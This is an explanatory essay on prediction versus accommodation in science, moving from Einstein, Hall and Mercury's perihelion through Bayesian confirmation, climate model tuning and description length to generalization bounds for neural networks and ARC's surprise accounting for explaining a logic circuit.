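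Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that whether a fact supports a theory should depend on whether the theorist used the fact to build it. John Worrall developed the idea and, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), still denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first. Under this rule of *use-novelty*, Mercury's orbit supports general relativity but not Hall's law, because Hall used the 43 arcseconds to find d. The reasoning is that a hypothesis chosen to fit a fact runs no risk of being refuted by it.

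Colin Howson objected that we often build hypotheses from data and rightly regard the data as strong support. Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn a thousand times, replacing it each time, and draws a black one 620 times. The hypothesis that about 62 percent of the tickets are black is built from the draws, and the draws are excellent evidence for it. For Howson, who was a Bayesian, support depends on how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true and how probable they are if it is false, not on how the hypothesis was devised. Notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe Howson's "Keynesian dissolution" of the issue, which attributes the apparent advantage of prediction to other factors.

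On Worrall's mature view, fitted data can support one version of a theory over its other versions, but they don't support the framework that all the versions share. This answers the urn example, because nobody doubts that the urn holds some proportion of black tickets, and the draws only have to determine which. Similarly, *if* gravity follows a single power of the distance, Mercury's advance is good evidence that the power is 2.00000016. It is no evidence that gravity follows a single power other than 2, because some value of d would have matched almost any advance. Howson and Worrall are closer on this point than they first appear. A Bayesian can also say that 43 arcseconds had no special probability under Hall's general idea before he chose d, and statisticians have formal penalties for that kind of flexibility.

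### How Einstein used the figure he already knew

Use-novelty depends on a clear sense of "used", which is easy to apply to Hall but harder to apply to Einstein. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein 2022) cites a letter of December 1907 in which Einstein already hoped that a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's motion, so he had this goal in mind for eight years.

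Einstein had also tried to match the observed figure before. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, calculated Mercury's advance from an earlier theory, known as the *Entwurf* ("outline"). Historians learned of this only in the late 1980s, when a copy of about fifty pages of their rough calculations became available. The first result was 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets together. Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. Besso apparently found the mistake first. They had made the earth's volume ten times too large, which made the sun's mass ten times too large. The mass is squared in the formula, so their result was a hundred times too large, and the *Entwurf* theory actually gave 18 arcseconds per century.

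That was less than half of what they needed, so they looked for other effects that could account for the remaining 25 arcseconds or so. The sun's rotation had far too small an effect, and in the wrong direction. Einstein did not publish the 18-arcsecond result and kept working on the theory. Janssen and Renn point out that by Karl Popper's standards he should have accepted that Mercury had falsified it. They consider his decision perfectly rational, since a result of 1,800 would have refuted the theory but one of 18 was only disappointing. They add that this makes an exact match look less important than people usually assume.

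Einstein gave up the theory in the fall of 1915. Weinstein argues that the main reason was a calculation about rotation. Einstein had believed since 1913 that the theory's equations allowed a certain description of space and time as seen from a rotating system, but several mistakes, including a wrong sign, had given him the answer he wanted. When he redid the work in September 1915, he found that the equations did not allow it and immediately suspected that the Mercury result suffered from the same fault. In a letter of November 28, after obtaining the 43, he listed the old figure of 18 among his reasons for abandoning the theory.

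Einstein used the known figure as a goal, a check for errors and a reason to drop one theory, but not to set any value in the new theory. The factor in front of the formula rose from 1.25π in 1913 to 3π in 1915, making the advance 2.4 times larger, because the field equations had changed. In the old calculation only the part of the gravitational field connected with time varied from place to place, while in the new one the spatial parts varied too, which Einstein told Besso would surprise him. Einstein arrived at the new equations by requiring the laws of gravitation to keep the same form in all coordinate systems, and he wrote to the mathematician David Hilbert that the 43 arcseconds per century followed "without any guiding hypotheses".

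A figure used as a check can still pass some information into a theory, because a scientist who tries many theories and keeps the one that fits has used the figure to choose it. We can estimate how much this matters with a made-up example. Suppose a false theory of gravity is equally likely to give any advance from 0 to 100 arcseconds. The chance that it lands between 40 and 50 is one in ten, so a match carries 3.3 bits of surprise. If a physicist tries two such theories, the chance that at least one matches is 19 percent, and a match carries 2.4 bits, about one bit less. Hall could in effect try every value of d, so a match was certain and carried no surprise.

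This is a better way to think about use than a yes or no, though the real numbers are unknowable. Nobody knows how many theories Einstein dropped before working out their implications for Mercury, or how he would have reacted to a result of 30 arcseconds per century.

The manuscript also shows how a known answer can influence a theory by affecting which results scientists recheck. Einstein and Besso rechecked a result of 1,821 because it was absurd, but the faulty rotation calculation went uncorrected for two years because its answer was welcome. If scientists recheck only the results they dislike, the mistakes that survive will tend to favor the answers they expect. The remedy is for other people to repeat the derivation. A month after Einstein's lecture, the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild sent him an exact solution for the sun's gravitational field, which Einstein had only approximated.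 Anyone can now derive 43 from the equations without knowing the figure beforehand.

### Old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour used the same case to make trouble for Bayesians. On their account, a rational person who learns some evidence *e* should change their confidence in a theory T according to the rule

P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e)

Evidence *e* supports a theory T if it raises the theory's probability, P(T). But by 1915 Einstein had known about Mercury's orbit for years, so for him P(e) was 1. If *e* is already certain, it is also certain given T, so P(e given T) is 1 as well, and Bayes' rule leaves P(T) unchanged. As Weinstein sets out the argument, it leads to the absurd conclusion that old evidence can never support a new theory.

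Einstein already knew the result, like a reader who has watched the coin tosses. It did not surprise him, so no hypothesis could make it less surprising to him.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replies that scientists learned in 1915 that Einstein's theory entails the advance they already knew about, and that this raised their confidence in the theory. Weinstein finds the reply reasonable but thinks the problem for Bayesians remains. The reply fits Einstein's experience well, since he later said that the result had given him heart palpitations. It fits a modern student less well. A student who hears about the theory, Mercury and the derivation in the same lecture has no earlier confidence in the theory for the derivation to raise, yet for them Mercury's advance is still evidence for the theory.

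Howson replied by asking what probability the evidence would have for someone who knew everything we know except *e*. This works for the student. It also matches the requirement that a reader may bring background knowledge but not knowledge of the outcome. It is harder to apply to Einstein, because he might not have spent those years on gravitation in the same way without the puzzle of Mercury. But we can judge how surprising 43 would be without reconstructing his life, because a physicist who knew Newton's theory and had never seen the observations would have expected zero.

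Evidence that is older than the theory even has some advantage. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that such evidence is less likely to be fabricated or manipulated. A researcher who has already announced a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. Le Verrier and Newcomb could not have adjusted their figures to fit a formula that did not yet exist.

### Severe tests and overfitting

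Deborah Mayo thinks use-novelty is a rough stand-in for severity, which matters more. A hypothesis passes a *severe* test if it fits the data and would very probably not have fit them if it were false. One of her examples is the average test score in a class. A teacher computes the average from the scores, so it is bound to fit them, but there is also almost no chance that it is wrong.

Mayo also discusses the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.7 arcseconds at the edge of the sun, and his earlier work had given half that. One telescope at Sobral in Brazil produced a figure close to the lower value. The astronomers discounted it because the star images on its plates were blurred, and concluded that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They used the same plates to form the hypothesis about the mirror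 and to support it. Mayo defends such inferences when the data would probably have looked different without the distortion. *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* replies that her criticism of use-novelty has a weakness and that the principle is still valuable.

Judging Hall's proposal by severity gives the right result. Mercury did not test his idea that gravity follows a slightly different power, since d could have been adjusted to fit almost any advance. The moon tested it severely, and it failed. The average score shows why a ban on used data would be too strict. But Mayo's standard requires us to judge how a hypothesis would have fared if it were false, which can be difficult for a theory as general as Einstein's. It is often easier to check whether somebody used the data, so such use remains a sensible warning sign.

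*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a further explanation of what is wrong with accommodation. Data contain errors as well as real patterns, and a hypothesis *overfits* when it follows the errors too. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting. They imagine two people fitting curves to data: Annie uses all of it, while Penny uses part of it and then correctly predicts the rest. If we know nothing about how they work, Penny's success is a reason to trust her curve more, because an overfitted curve would probably have missed the remaining points. That reason loses its force if we can see that Annie soundly balanced simplicity against fit.

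This seems right about curves, but it does not explain Hall's failure. The error in Newcomb's figure of 43 arcseconds per century was small, and removing it would have changed d only slightly. Hall fitted a real effect accurately with a law of the wrong form. More observations of Mercury's perihelion would only have made d more precise, so exposing the mistake required observing a different kind of orbit.

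*Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2022) views fitting more favorably. It argues that Newton wanted more than correct predictions; he also wanted phenomena to measure a theory's quantities accurately. Newton had shown that the perihelia would move if the exponent were not exactly 2, so their near stillness measures the exponent. Hall was working in this tradition, and on this view he did nothing wrong when he used Mercury to measure d. But he needed other bodies to give the same value, and the moon gave one too close to zero.

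General relativity later faced a similar challenge. In 1967 the physicists Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the sun was slightly flattened, enough to cause about 3 of the 43 arcseconds under Newtonian gravity. That would have left about 40 for general relativity to explain. Einstein's formula gives 43 and has no constant that could be adjusted to give 40, so a sun that flattened would have counted against his explanation. A rival theory by Dicke and Carl Brans had an adjustable constant and could fit the lower figure. Later measurements found that the sun was much rounder than Dicke and Goldenberg had reported, which restored the agreement with Einstein's figure.

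### Climate models tuned to past temperatures

Climate scientists argue about the same issue. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells, and modelers have to represent processes smaller than a cell, such as the formation of individual clouds, with simplified formulas. Observations do not determine all the numbers in these formulas, so modelers tune them until the model behaves realistically. If a modeler has tuned a model with the temperature record of the last 150 years, critics call it double-counting to also treat the model's match with that record as evidence in its favor.

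Different mistakes can cancel. In a simple model, warming equals the climate's sensitivity multiplied by the *forcing*, the change in the balance between the energy reaching and leaving the planet. Greenhouse gases increase the forcing, and aerosols, tiny particles that mostly reflect sunlight, reduce it by an uncertain amount. A model with a sensitivity of 0.5 °C per unit of forcing and a past forcing of 2.4 units gives 1.2 °C of warming, and so does a model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a forcing of 1.5. Both match the past exactly, but if the forcing later reaches 4 units, the first predicts 2.0 °C of warming and the second 3.2 °C.

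Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl defended double-counting in 2013. On their Bayesian account, tuning is a way of testing many versions of a model against the data. The versions that fit gain support, and the model as a whole can gain support over a rival if its versions tend to make the data more probable. They accept that strong claims about a model's reliability are often unjustified, but attribute this to other difficulties rather than to the double use of data.

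Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 with a weaker form of predictivism, the view that successful predictions count for more than accommodations. He agreed that data used for tuning can provide some support. But he argued that a successful prediction often supports a climate model more strongly than a match produced by tuning, so scientists have some reason to distrust such matches. The two positions differ more over what outsiders can know about a model than over the mathematics. If we could list every version that the modelers might have built, and say how probable each one made the temperature record, we could calculate the support directly. Nobody can do this for a large climate model, so a successful prediction of something its makers had not tuned it to match is useful evidence of its quality.

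Climate modelers face the same question as Einstein about what counts as "using" a known result, since they all know roughly how much the planet has warmed. Even a team that never tunes its model to the record may look harder for errors in a version that warms too much. In 2020, Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology described how their team had deliberately tuned its model to match the historical warming, mainly by changing how it represents clouds so that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3 °C. Because their paper discloses this, readers know not to count the match as a prediction.

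A better test needs an outcome that the modelers could not have known. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and left a sunlight-reflecting haze in the upper atmosphere. Early in 1992, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA used a climate model to forecast that the planet would cool by about half a degree before the end of that year, and it did. But the haze lasted only a few years, so this success is weaker evidence that the model correctly predicts the effect of decades of carbon dioxide.

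## One number that fits any data

Hall's law had one adjustable number, which could be set to match almost any motion of Mercury's perihelion. No single value matched both Mercury and the moon, and Brown used this to rule the law out. This suggests that a hypothesis with few adjustable numbers and many facts to cover should be too small to contain a copy of those facts.

The mathematician John von Neumann used to joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. A *parameter* is an adjustable number in a formula, such as Hall's d. According to *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (Jin and Yuan, 2024), the physicist Enrico Fermi repeated the joke in 1953 to criticize a model by Freeman Dyson.

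People have since tried to draw the elephant, but the parameters they used are hard to count. One attempt needed more than twenty. Another used four complex numbers, which amount to eight parameters because each has two parts. Jin and Yuan drew an elephant's face by adding four cosine waves to a circle. They kept waves 1, 3, 7 and 8 and set the others to zero. There are 70 ways to pick four waves out of eight, so the choice contains about six bits of information that a count of four parameters leaves out.

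In 2018 Steven Piantadosi published a formula that can draw any shape with one parameter. Jin and Yuan object that this is only a form of encoding, because the parameter needs hundreds or thousands of digits. Piantadosi was also arguing that counting parameters fails to measure a model's complexity.

### Storing data in the digits

Building on such results, Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth formula that fits any list of data:

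f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in the list, counting from zero, τ is the number of bits of accuracy for each point, and α is the only parameter. With suitable values of α, the formula produces outlines of animals, a recording of a man's voice saying "Hello world", and small color pictures of frogs and trucks.

A simpler version of the method shows where the data are stored. Suppose the data are 0.75, 0.3125 and 0.5625, and four bits of accuracy are enough for each.

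1. Write each value in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. The values become 0.1100, 0.0101 and 0.1001.
2. Join the digits into one number, 0.110001011001. In decimal form, α = 0.771728515625.
3. To recover the first value, read α itself. It is within a sixteenth of 0.75.
4. To recover the second, multiply α by 16 and drop the whole part. This leaves 0.34765625, which is within a sixteenth of 0.3125.
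5. Multiply by 16 and drop the whole part again. This leaves 0.5625, the third value.

Multiplying a binary number by 16 moves its digits four places to the left, and dropping the whole part then removes the value the reader has just recovered. The sine formula does much the same thing, because a sine repeats after every full turn, so whole turns don't change its value. Boué calls this step applying makeup.

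A thousand data points at 8 bits each need an α of 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. An ordinary number in a computer has about 16 digits, so Boué had to use software that handles longer numbers. To show that the formula has learned nothing, he fitted it to 95 daily values of the S&P 500 stock index, which took about 230 digits. The formula reproduced those 95 values, but its output was random from the 96th day on. The lookup table of coin tosses also couldn't predict toss 41, because it had no entry for it.

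A real number has infinitely many digits, so it can store any amount of information. *Elegance, Facts, and Scientific Truths* (2024) recalls a remark by the mathematician Émile Borel that a single real number could contain the answers to every yes-or-no question anyone can ask in a human language. Limiting the number of parameters therefore does not create a *bottleneck*, a limit on how much information can pass from the hypothesis to the reader.

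### Criteria that count parameters

This is a problem for some standard statistical tools. Hitchcock and Sober's cure for overfitting was to balance simplicity against fit, and a popular way to do that is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. In the form that Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, gives, a higher score is better:

AIC = ln P(data given the best-fitting version) − number of parameters

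For example, a dataset might contain a thousand points, each rounded to one of 256 levels. A model with no parameters that treats all levels as equally likely gives the data a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, so its score is the logarithm of that, about −5,545. The one-number formula gives the same data a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, and loses one point for its parameter, so its score is −1. That is more than 5,500 points higher, and the gap would be about as large if the data were pure noise.

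A statistician can fairly object that AIC was never meant for such a formula. Its penalty of one point per parameter assumes that the predictions change smoothly with the parameter, but a tiny change in α scrambles the predictions for all but the first few data points. However, we can't tell whether that assumption holds just by counting parameters.

The trouble also arises with ordinary models. The Poisson and geometric distributions are two standard ways to describe how counts vary, such as the number of calls a shop gets in an hour. Each has one parameter, so AIC always picks whichever fits better. But the Poisson model fits data more easily. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* compares several methods of correcting for this. They all tend to penalize the Poisson model, but by different amounts.

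A better approach is to measure what a model could have fitted. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016) calls this a model's "wiggle room" and measures it by how accurately the model fits random data. The one-number formula fits all random data, so it has as much wiggle room as possible. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* relates complexity to the number of versions of a model that we could distinguish using data. If there are M such versions, the complexity approaches log M as the amount of data grows. An α with 8,000 bits has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ distinguishable settings, so its complexity is 8,000 bits. Hall's exponent had only two significant digits, which take about seven bits, plus a few more to place the decimal point. Both laws have one parameter, but α holds about a thousand times as much information as Hall's exponent.

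### Counting bits instead

The *two-part description length* of some data is the number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis, plus the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis:

total = L(hypothesis) + log₂(1 / P(data given the hypothesis))

The second term is the surprise that remains once the reader has the hypothesis, and the sum is the "Total" column in the table of coin tosses. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the sum as the length of a message from Alice to Bob. Alice first sends a hypothesis, then sends whatever else Bob needs to reconstruct the data exactly. She chooses the hypothesis that makes the whole message shortest.

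Suppose Alice and Bob have the same 10,000 photographs, half of them showing a cat, and Alice wants to tell Bob which ones. Sending the answers one by one takes 10,000 bits. If a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write gets 95 percent of the photographs right, she can send the rule and then a list of its mistakes. An efficient list takes about 2,900 bits, so the total is about 3,900, and the rule is worth sending even though it is sometimes wrong.

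The one-number formula saves no bits, because a thousand data points take 8,000 bits to send whether Alice sends them directly or as α. If she stored only four bits of each point in α, she would have to send the other four separately, for the same total. Yudkowsky makes this point about coin tosses in *Occam's Razor*. Storing one more result makes a program fit twice as well, but the extra bit should also halve its plausibility.

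In a two-part code, Alice must decide how precisely to write each parameter. More digits improve the fit but lengthen the hypothesis, and a good compromise is hard to find for a model with millions of parameters.

### What a short hypothesis guarantees

Adding the two lengths together is justified because it favors short hypotheses that fit the data, and there is reason to expect these to keep working. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains informally that a bad hypothesis is unlikely to fit many examples by accident, and that there are only a few short hypotheses that could.

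Suppose a hypothesis is wrong about 10 percent of all cases. The chance that it gets 100 independent examples right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But someone who tries many bad hypotheses has many chances to find a lucky one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, provided that no description is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. With 10 bits there are at most 1,024 hypotheses, and the chance that any bad one passes is below 3 percent. With 20 bits the limit is about a million, and we should not be surprised if a bad one passes.

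A more general version allows for hypotheses that make some mistakes on the known examples. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use it in this form, here for error rates between 0 and 1:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The *training error* is the fraction of the n known examples that the hypothesis gets wrong, and the *true error* is the fraction it would get wrong among all cases from the same source. L is the description length in bits. The inequality holds for every hypothesis at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

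With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.19 for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits. The rule about cats got 5 percent of the photographs wrong, so its true error is at most 0.24. A lookup table takes 10,000 bits and makes no mistakes on the known photographs, but its square root is 0.59. Tossing a coin gives an error of 0.50 on yes-or-no questions, so the table has no useful guarantee. Even a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the examples must be shorter than about 7,200 bits for its guarantee to beat a coin toss.

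If somebody chooses a hypothesis without looking at the 10,000 examples and then tests it on them, only one hypothesis could fit them by luck, so the term with L disappears. The square root then falls to 0.015, however long the hypothesis is. A hypothesis fitted to the data can still have a guarantee if it is short, so a size limit in effect replaces use-novelty.

The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones. Hall's law was short and fitted Mercury well, so the guarantee would have held for further observations of Mercury, but it would not have covered observations of the moon.

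### The choice of language

All of this assumes that we know how long a hypothesis is. In *The Simplest Hypothesis*, Harman (1988) shows why that is harder than it looks. Suppose a quantity Y has the values 2, 6, 8 and 18 when X is 1, 3, 4 and 9. The obvious hypothesis is Y = 2X. Another is

Y = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9)

This also fits, because the added product is zero at all four points. When X is 7, the first hypothesis gives 14 and the second gives −130. The second is longer, but only in our notation. We could introduce a symbol $ so that "2$X" means the whole right-hand side, or name the whole hypothesis with one symbol. Jin and Yuan note that somebody could likewise define an "elephant" curve and draw the elephant with no parameters.

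Harman suggests measuring a hypothesis by the work needed to use it instead of by its length. To get a number out of "2$7", a person must first unpack it into the long formula, so the new symbol saves no work. But on its own this measure would favor lookup tables, since looking up an answer takes only one step.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a harder case. In Harman's version, an emerald is *grue* if it is green and observed before the year 2000, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed before 2000 was both green and grue, so "all emeralds are grue" fitted those observations as well as "all emeralds are green", and it is just as short. (New emeralds have still been green, but anyone can choose a later date.) We define "grue" using "green" and "blue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue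 if observed before 2000 and bleen otherwise, so we can't reject "grue" just because it is a compound word.

Defenders of description length usually answer with the *invariance theorem*. A program written in one general-purpose computer language can run programs written in another. If this interpreter takes 1,000 bits, any hypothesis is at most 1,000 bits longer in the first language than in the second. Kelly objects that the interpreter can be as long as we like, so a person who wants to reverse a ranking of hypotheses can look for a language that does it. He adds that the ranking also depends on choices made before a computer is involved, because an instrument that records "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue" would also reverse which sequences look simple.

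A constant of 1,000 bits matters less as the amount of data grows. With 10,000 examples it can add 0.19 to the guaranteed error, but with a million it adds less than 0.02.

The error guarantee holds despite the objection, because it applies to any language fixed before anyone sees the examples. There are too few short names for every hypothesis to have one. The guarantee doesn't cover names invented afterwards, as with the codebook for coin tosses. But it gives us no reason to prefer green to grue. The two hypotheses agree about every emerald observed before 2000, so if one has a low error on emeralds from that period, so does the other. To choose between them, we need a reason to think that emeralds observed later will resemble the earlier ones, and the mathematics assumes that they will.

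### Whether simplicity leads to the truth

Many people want to go beyond a guarantee about errors and say that the simpler of two hypotheses is more likely to be true. Kelly compares this to learning the temperature from a broken thermometer. A preference for simplicity favors the same hypothesis whether the world is simple or complicated, so it provides no information about which it is.

He also points out that the error guarantee works because the set of short hypotheses is small, and has little to do with simplicity as such. A learner who fixed in advance a small set of very long hypotheses, and used only those, would get the same guarantee.

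Kelly is just as critical of a Bayesian argument. Suppose a simple theory can be true in only one way, and a complex one in 100 ways. We give each theory a probability of one half, so each version of the complex theory gets 1 in 200. If the data then rule out all but one version of the complex theory, the simple theory is 100 times more probable. But giving the theories equal probability had already made the simple one 100 times more probable than each version of the complex one. If we had instead given equal probability to all 101 possibilities, the simple theory would have no advantage.

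The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has made a related criticism of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives each computer program a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of length. He argued in 2016 that this weighting amounts to assuming that any patterns in the data are ones a computer could work out, and that it does not justify a preference for simplicity. He has since defended a more modest argument from learning theory, in which simplicity is a means to reliable learning and not a sign of truth.

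Kelly also proposes that a preference for simplicity gets us to the truth with the fewest changes of mind. Suppose an astronomer counts a planet's moons with better and better telescopes. If she always answers with the number seen so far, she changes her answer only when a new moon appears. If she guesses three before seeing any, years of empty searches may lead her to change her answer to zero. If the three moons then turn up, she will have changed her mind at least once more than necessary.

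Hall's law was short and fitted the known excess but was false, which shows that Kelly's warning is sound. A rule that requires hypotheses to be short can still keep copies of the outcome out of them, even if it doesn't guarantee that they are true, because a short hypothesis cannot hold a copy of a large amount of data.

### Networks large enough to memorize

For a time, neural networks seemed to be an exception to the connection between size and reliability. A neural network is a program with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs match the examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a standard collection of 50,000 photographs in ten categories with random ones, then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, which is possible only by memorizing. Yet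 networks of the same design, trained on the correct labels, classified new photographs well.

Fifty thousand random labels with ten possible values contain about 166,000 bits. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each takes up 32 million bits, so it has ample room for a lookup table. With 32 million bits in the error formula, the square root is about 15, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that cannot exceed 1.

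But L can be the length of any complete description of the trained network, and a file listing its parameters is rarely the shortest. A network that has memorized random labels has no description much shorter than the labels, while one trained on real labels may have a far shorter description, even if its design and file size are the same. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that such results never required a new theory of learning. On this view, a model can be as flexible as we like if it has a soft preference for some solutions over others. The paper also argues that simple linear models show some of the same surprising behavior. Yang and colleagues still describe it as debated whether reasoning from simplicity works for very large networks.

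Yang and colleagues estimate the description length without looking at the parameters. Alice and Bob start with the same photographs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice sends the labels in batches. After each batch, they both train the network on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. By the end, Bob can build the final network without having received any of its parameters. The *regret* is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus the number needed to send the labels using the final network. Yang and colleagues prove that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper limit on one measure of description length. In their experiments on two collections of photographs, the regret also tracked the gap between training error and test error, with correlations above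 0.9. With random labels, no batch helps to predict the next, so the regret would be at least the full 166,000 bits.

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale. They learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and researchers measure their average prediction error, called the *loss*. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models have hundreds of times more parameters than their training data has documents. Earlier researchers who treated each document as one example had to compress a model more than a hundredfold to get any guarantee, which ruined its performance.

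Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead. A typical model in their study trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and they could round each parameter to about three bits with little harm. In their example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the training loss is about 2 units, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The guarantee adds about 1.8 units, which raises the number of tokens to about 45. That is much worse than the model's actual performance but far better than guessing among 50,000. The guarantee only covers which token might have come next in the passages the model trained on, not entirely new documents.

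Qiu and colleagues found a much shorter description in 2026. Their method describes how to train a "student" model:

1. The student generates many samples of text, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
2. A "teacher" model, which is learning from real text, picks one of them.
3. The student trains on that sample, and the description records only its number in the list.

The more the student already agrees with the teacher, the fewer bits each choice takes. By this measure, larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even though the largest had about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The resulting guarantees were the best so far for language models with billions of parameters, and they improved as models grew. The method also detects memorizing. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training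 loss kept falling, but the guarantee was best after about one pass. Strictly speaking, the method gives a short description of the student, not of the teacher it imitates.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply the idea to a later stage of training, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. They started from a language model with four billion parameters and described only the changes that this practice made. They trained a teacher with no limit on size, then trained a student to imitate it with very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. On average, the student's changes were nearly 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percent below the student's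 actual accuracy and 9 to 51 percent above the original model's.

Here the original model serves as the codebook did for coin tosses. The changes can be short because the reader already has the model's four billion parameters to interpret them. This is legitimate only if the original model did not depend on the practice problems. Many of those problems came from public datasets, and if the original model was trained on them, it would already contain part of the answers. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee fails if users ask a different kind of question from those in training.

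### Gods, witches and explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch thinks we should judge explanations by whether they are *hard to vary*, not by whether they are simple, because "the gods did it" is a very simple theory. In a good explanation, he argues, every detail is needed, so nobody can change one without spoiling the explanation. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the harvest goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter, who must spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute another god with another grievance and still explain winter. The modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, is much harder to vary because the same tilt must also account for the length of the days and for summer in Australia during the European winter.

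Yudkowsky's *Occam's Razor* contains an answer to this, although it does not mention Deutsch. Suppose someone explains the sequence 0101010101 by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The explanation is short, but nobody could predict the sequence from it. To make that possible, it would have to add that she made the sequence come out 0101010101, which includes all the data. The witch is then what Yudkowsky calls a "useless prologue" that only makes the message longer. Kitcher's template about God's will had the same problem, because somebody had to fill in the outcome.

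Yudkowsky adds that gods seem simple only because people already understand anger. People grasp "Thor was angry" much more easily than Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, but a computer program that simulates an angry mind would have to be far longer than one that simulates the equations.

The two standards often give the same result. The one-number formula fails Deutsch's test because anyone can alter a data point and work out a new α that fits the altered list just as well. It fails Yudkowsky's because α is as long as the data. The standards give different results in the game about the stolen diamond. "The diamond ceased to exist" is shorter than any story about a thief, so it does better on length, but it fails Deutsch's test because it would work equally well for a missing painting or a missing guard. It fails on length only when the players also have to explain enough other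 facts, such as a cut alarm wire and a thief who is suddenly rich. However, nobody has a unit for how hard an explanation is to vary, so two people who disagree about a case under Deutsch's standard cannot settle it by calculation.

They also disagree about what an explanation is for. Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but gives no reasons. He argues that scientists would still have work to do, because they want to understand why things happen. Description length measures only how well a hypothesis predicts and how much space it takes up. A program that simulated every particle in a closed vessel might be short and entirely accurate, yet a chemist could run it many times without learning why a flame inside it goes out.

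## A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, wants a measure like description length for explanations of why a particular program behaves as it does. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) proposes one and tries it on a small logic circuit.

The circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. In the top half, seven AND and OR gates combine the eight inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one value is left. Seven gates in the bottom half do the same with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. Some wires also have NOT gates. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

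*Surprise accounting* scores an explanation of this fact by adding two numbers:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first number counts the things that must be true of the circuit, for no known reason, if the explanation is to fit it. Each yes-or-no fact of this kind costs one bit. The second is the surprise that the 256 outputs still carry for a reader who has the explanation. The sum works much like a two-part description length. Hilton compares four explanations, each of which adds something to the one before:

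| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, a reader expects TRUE half the time, so each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise.

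The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each output then carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, so this one-bit explanation reduces the total by almost 150 bits.

The third explanation compares the two halves. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate where the eight inputs enter, so the two halves start with opposite values. In the later layers, either both wires of a pair have a NOT gate or neither does. There are eight pairs at the start and seven in the later layers, so the pattern takes 15 bits to describe.

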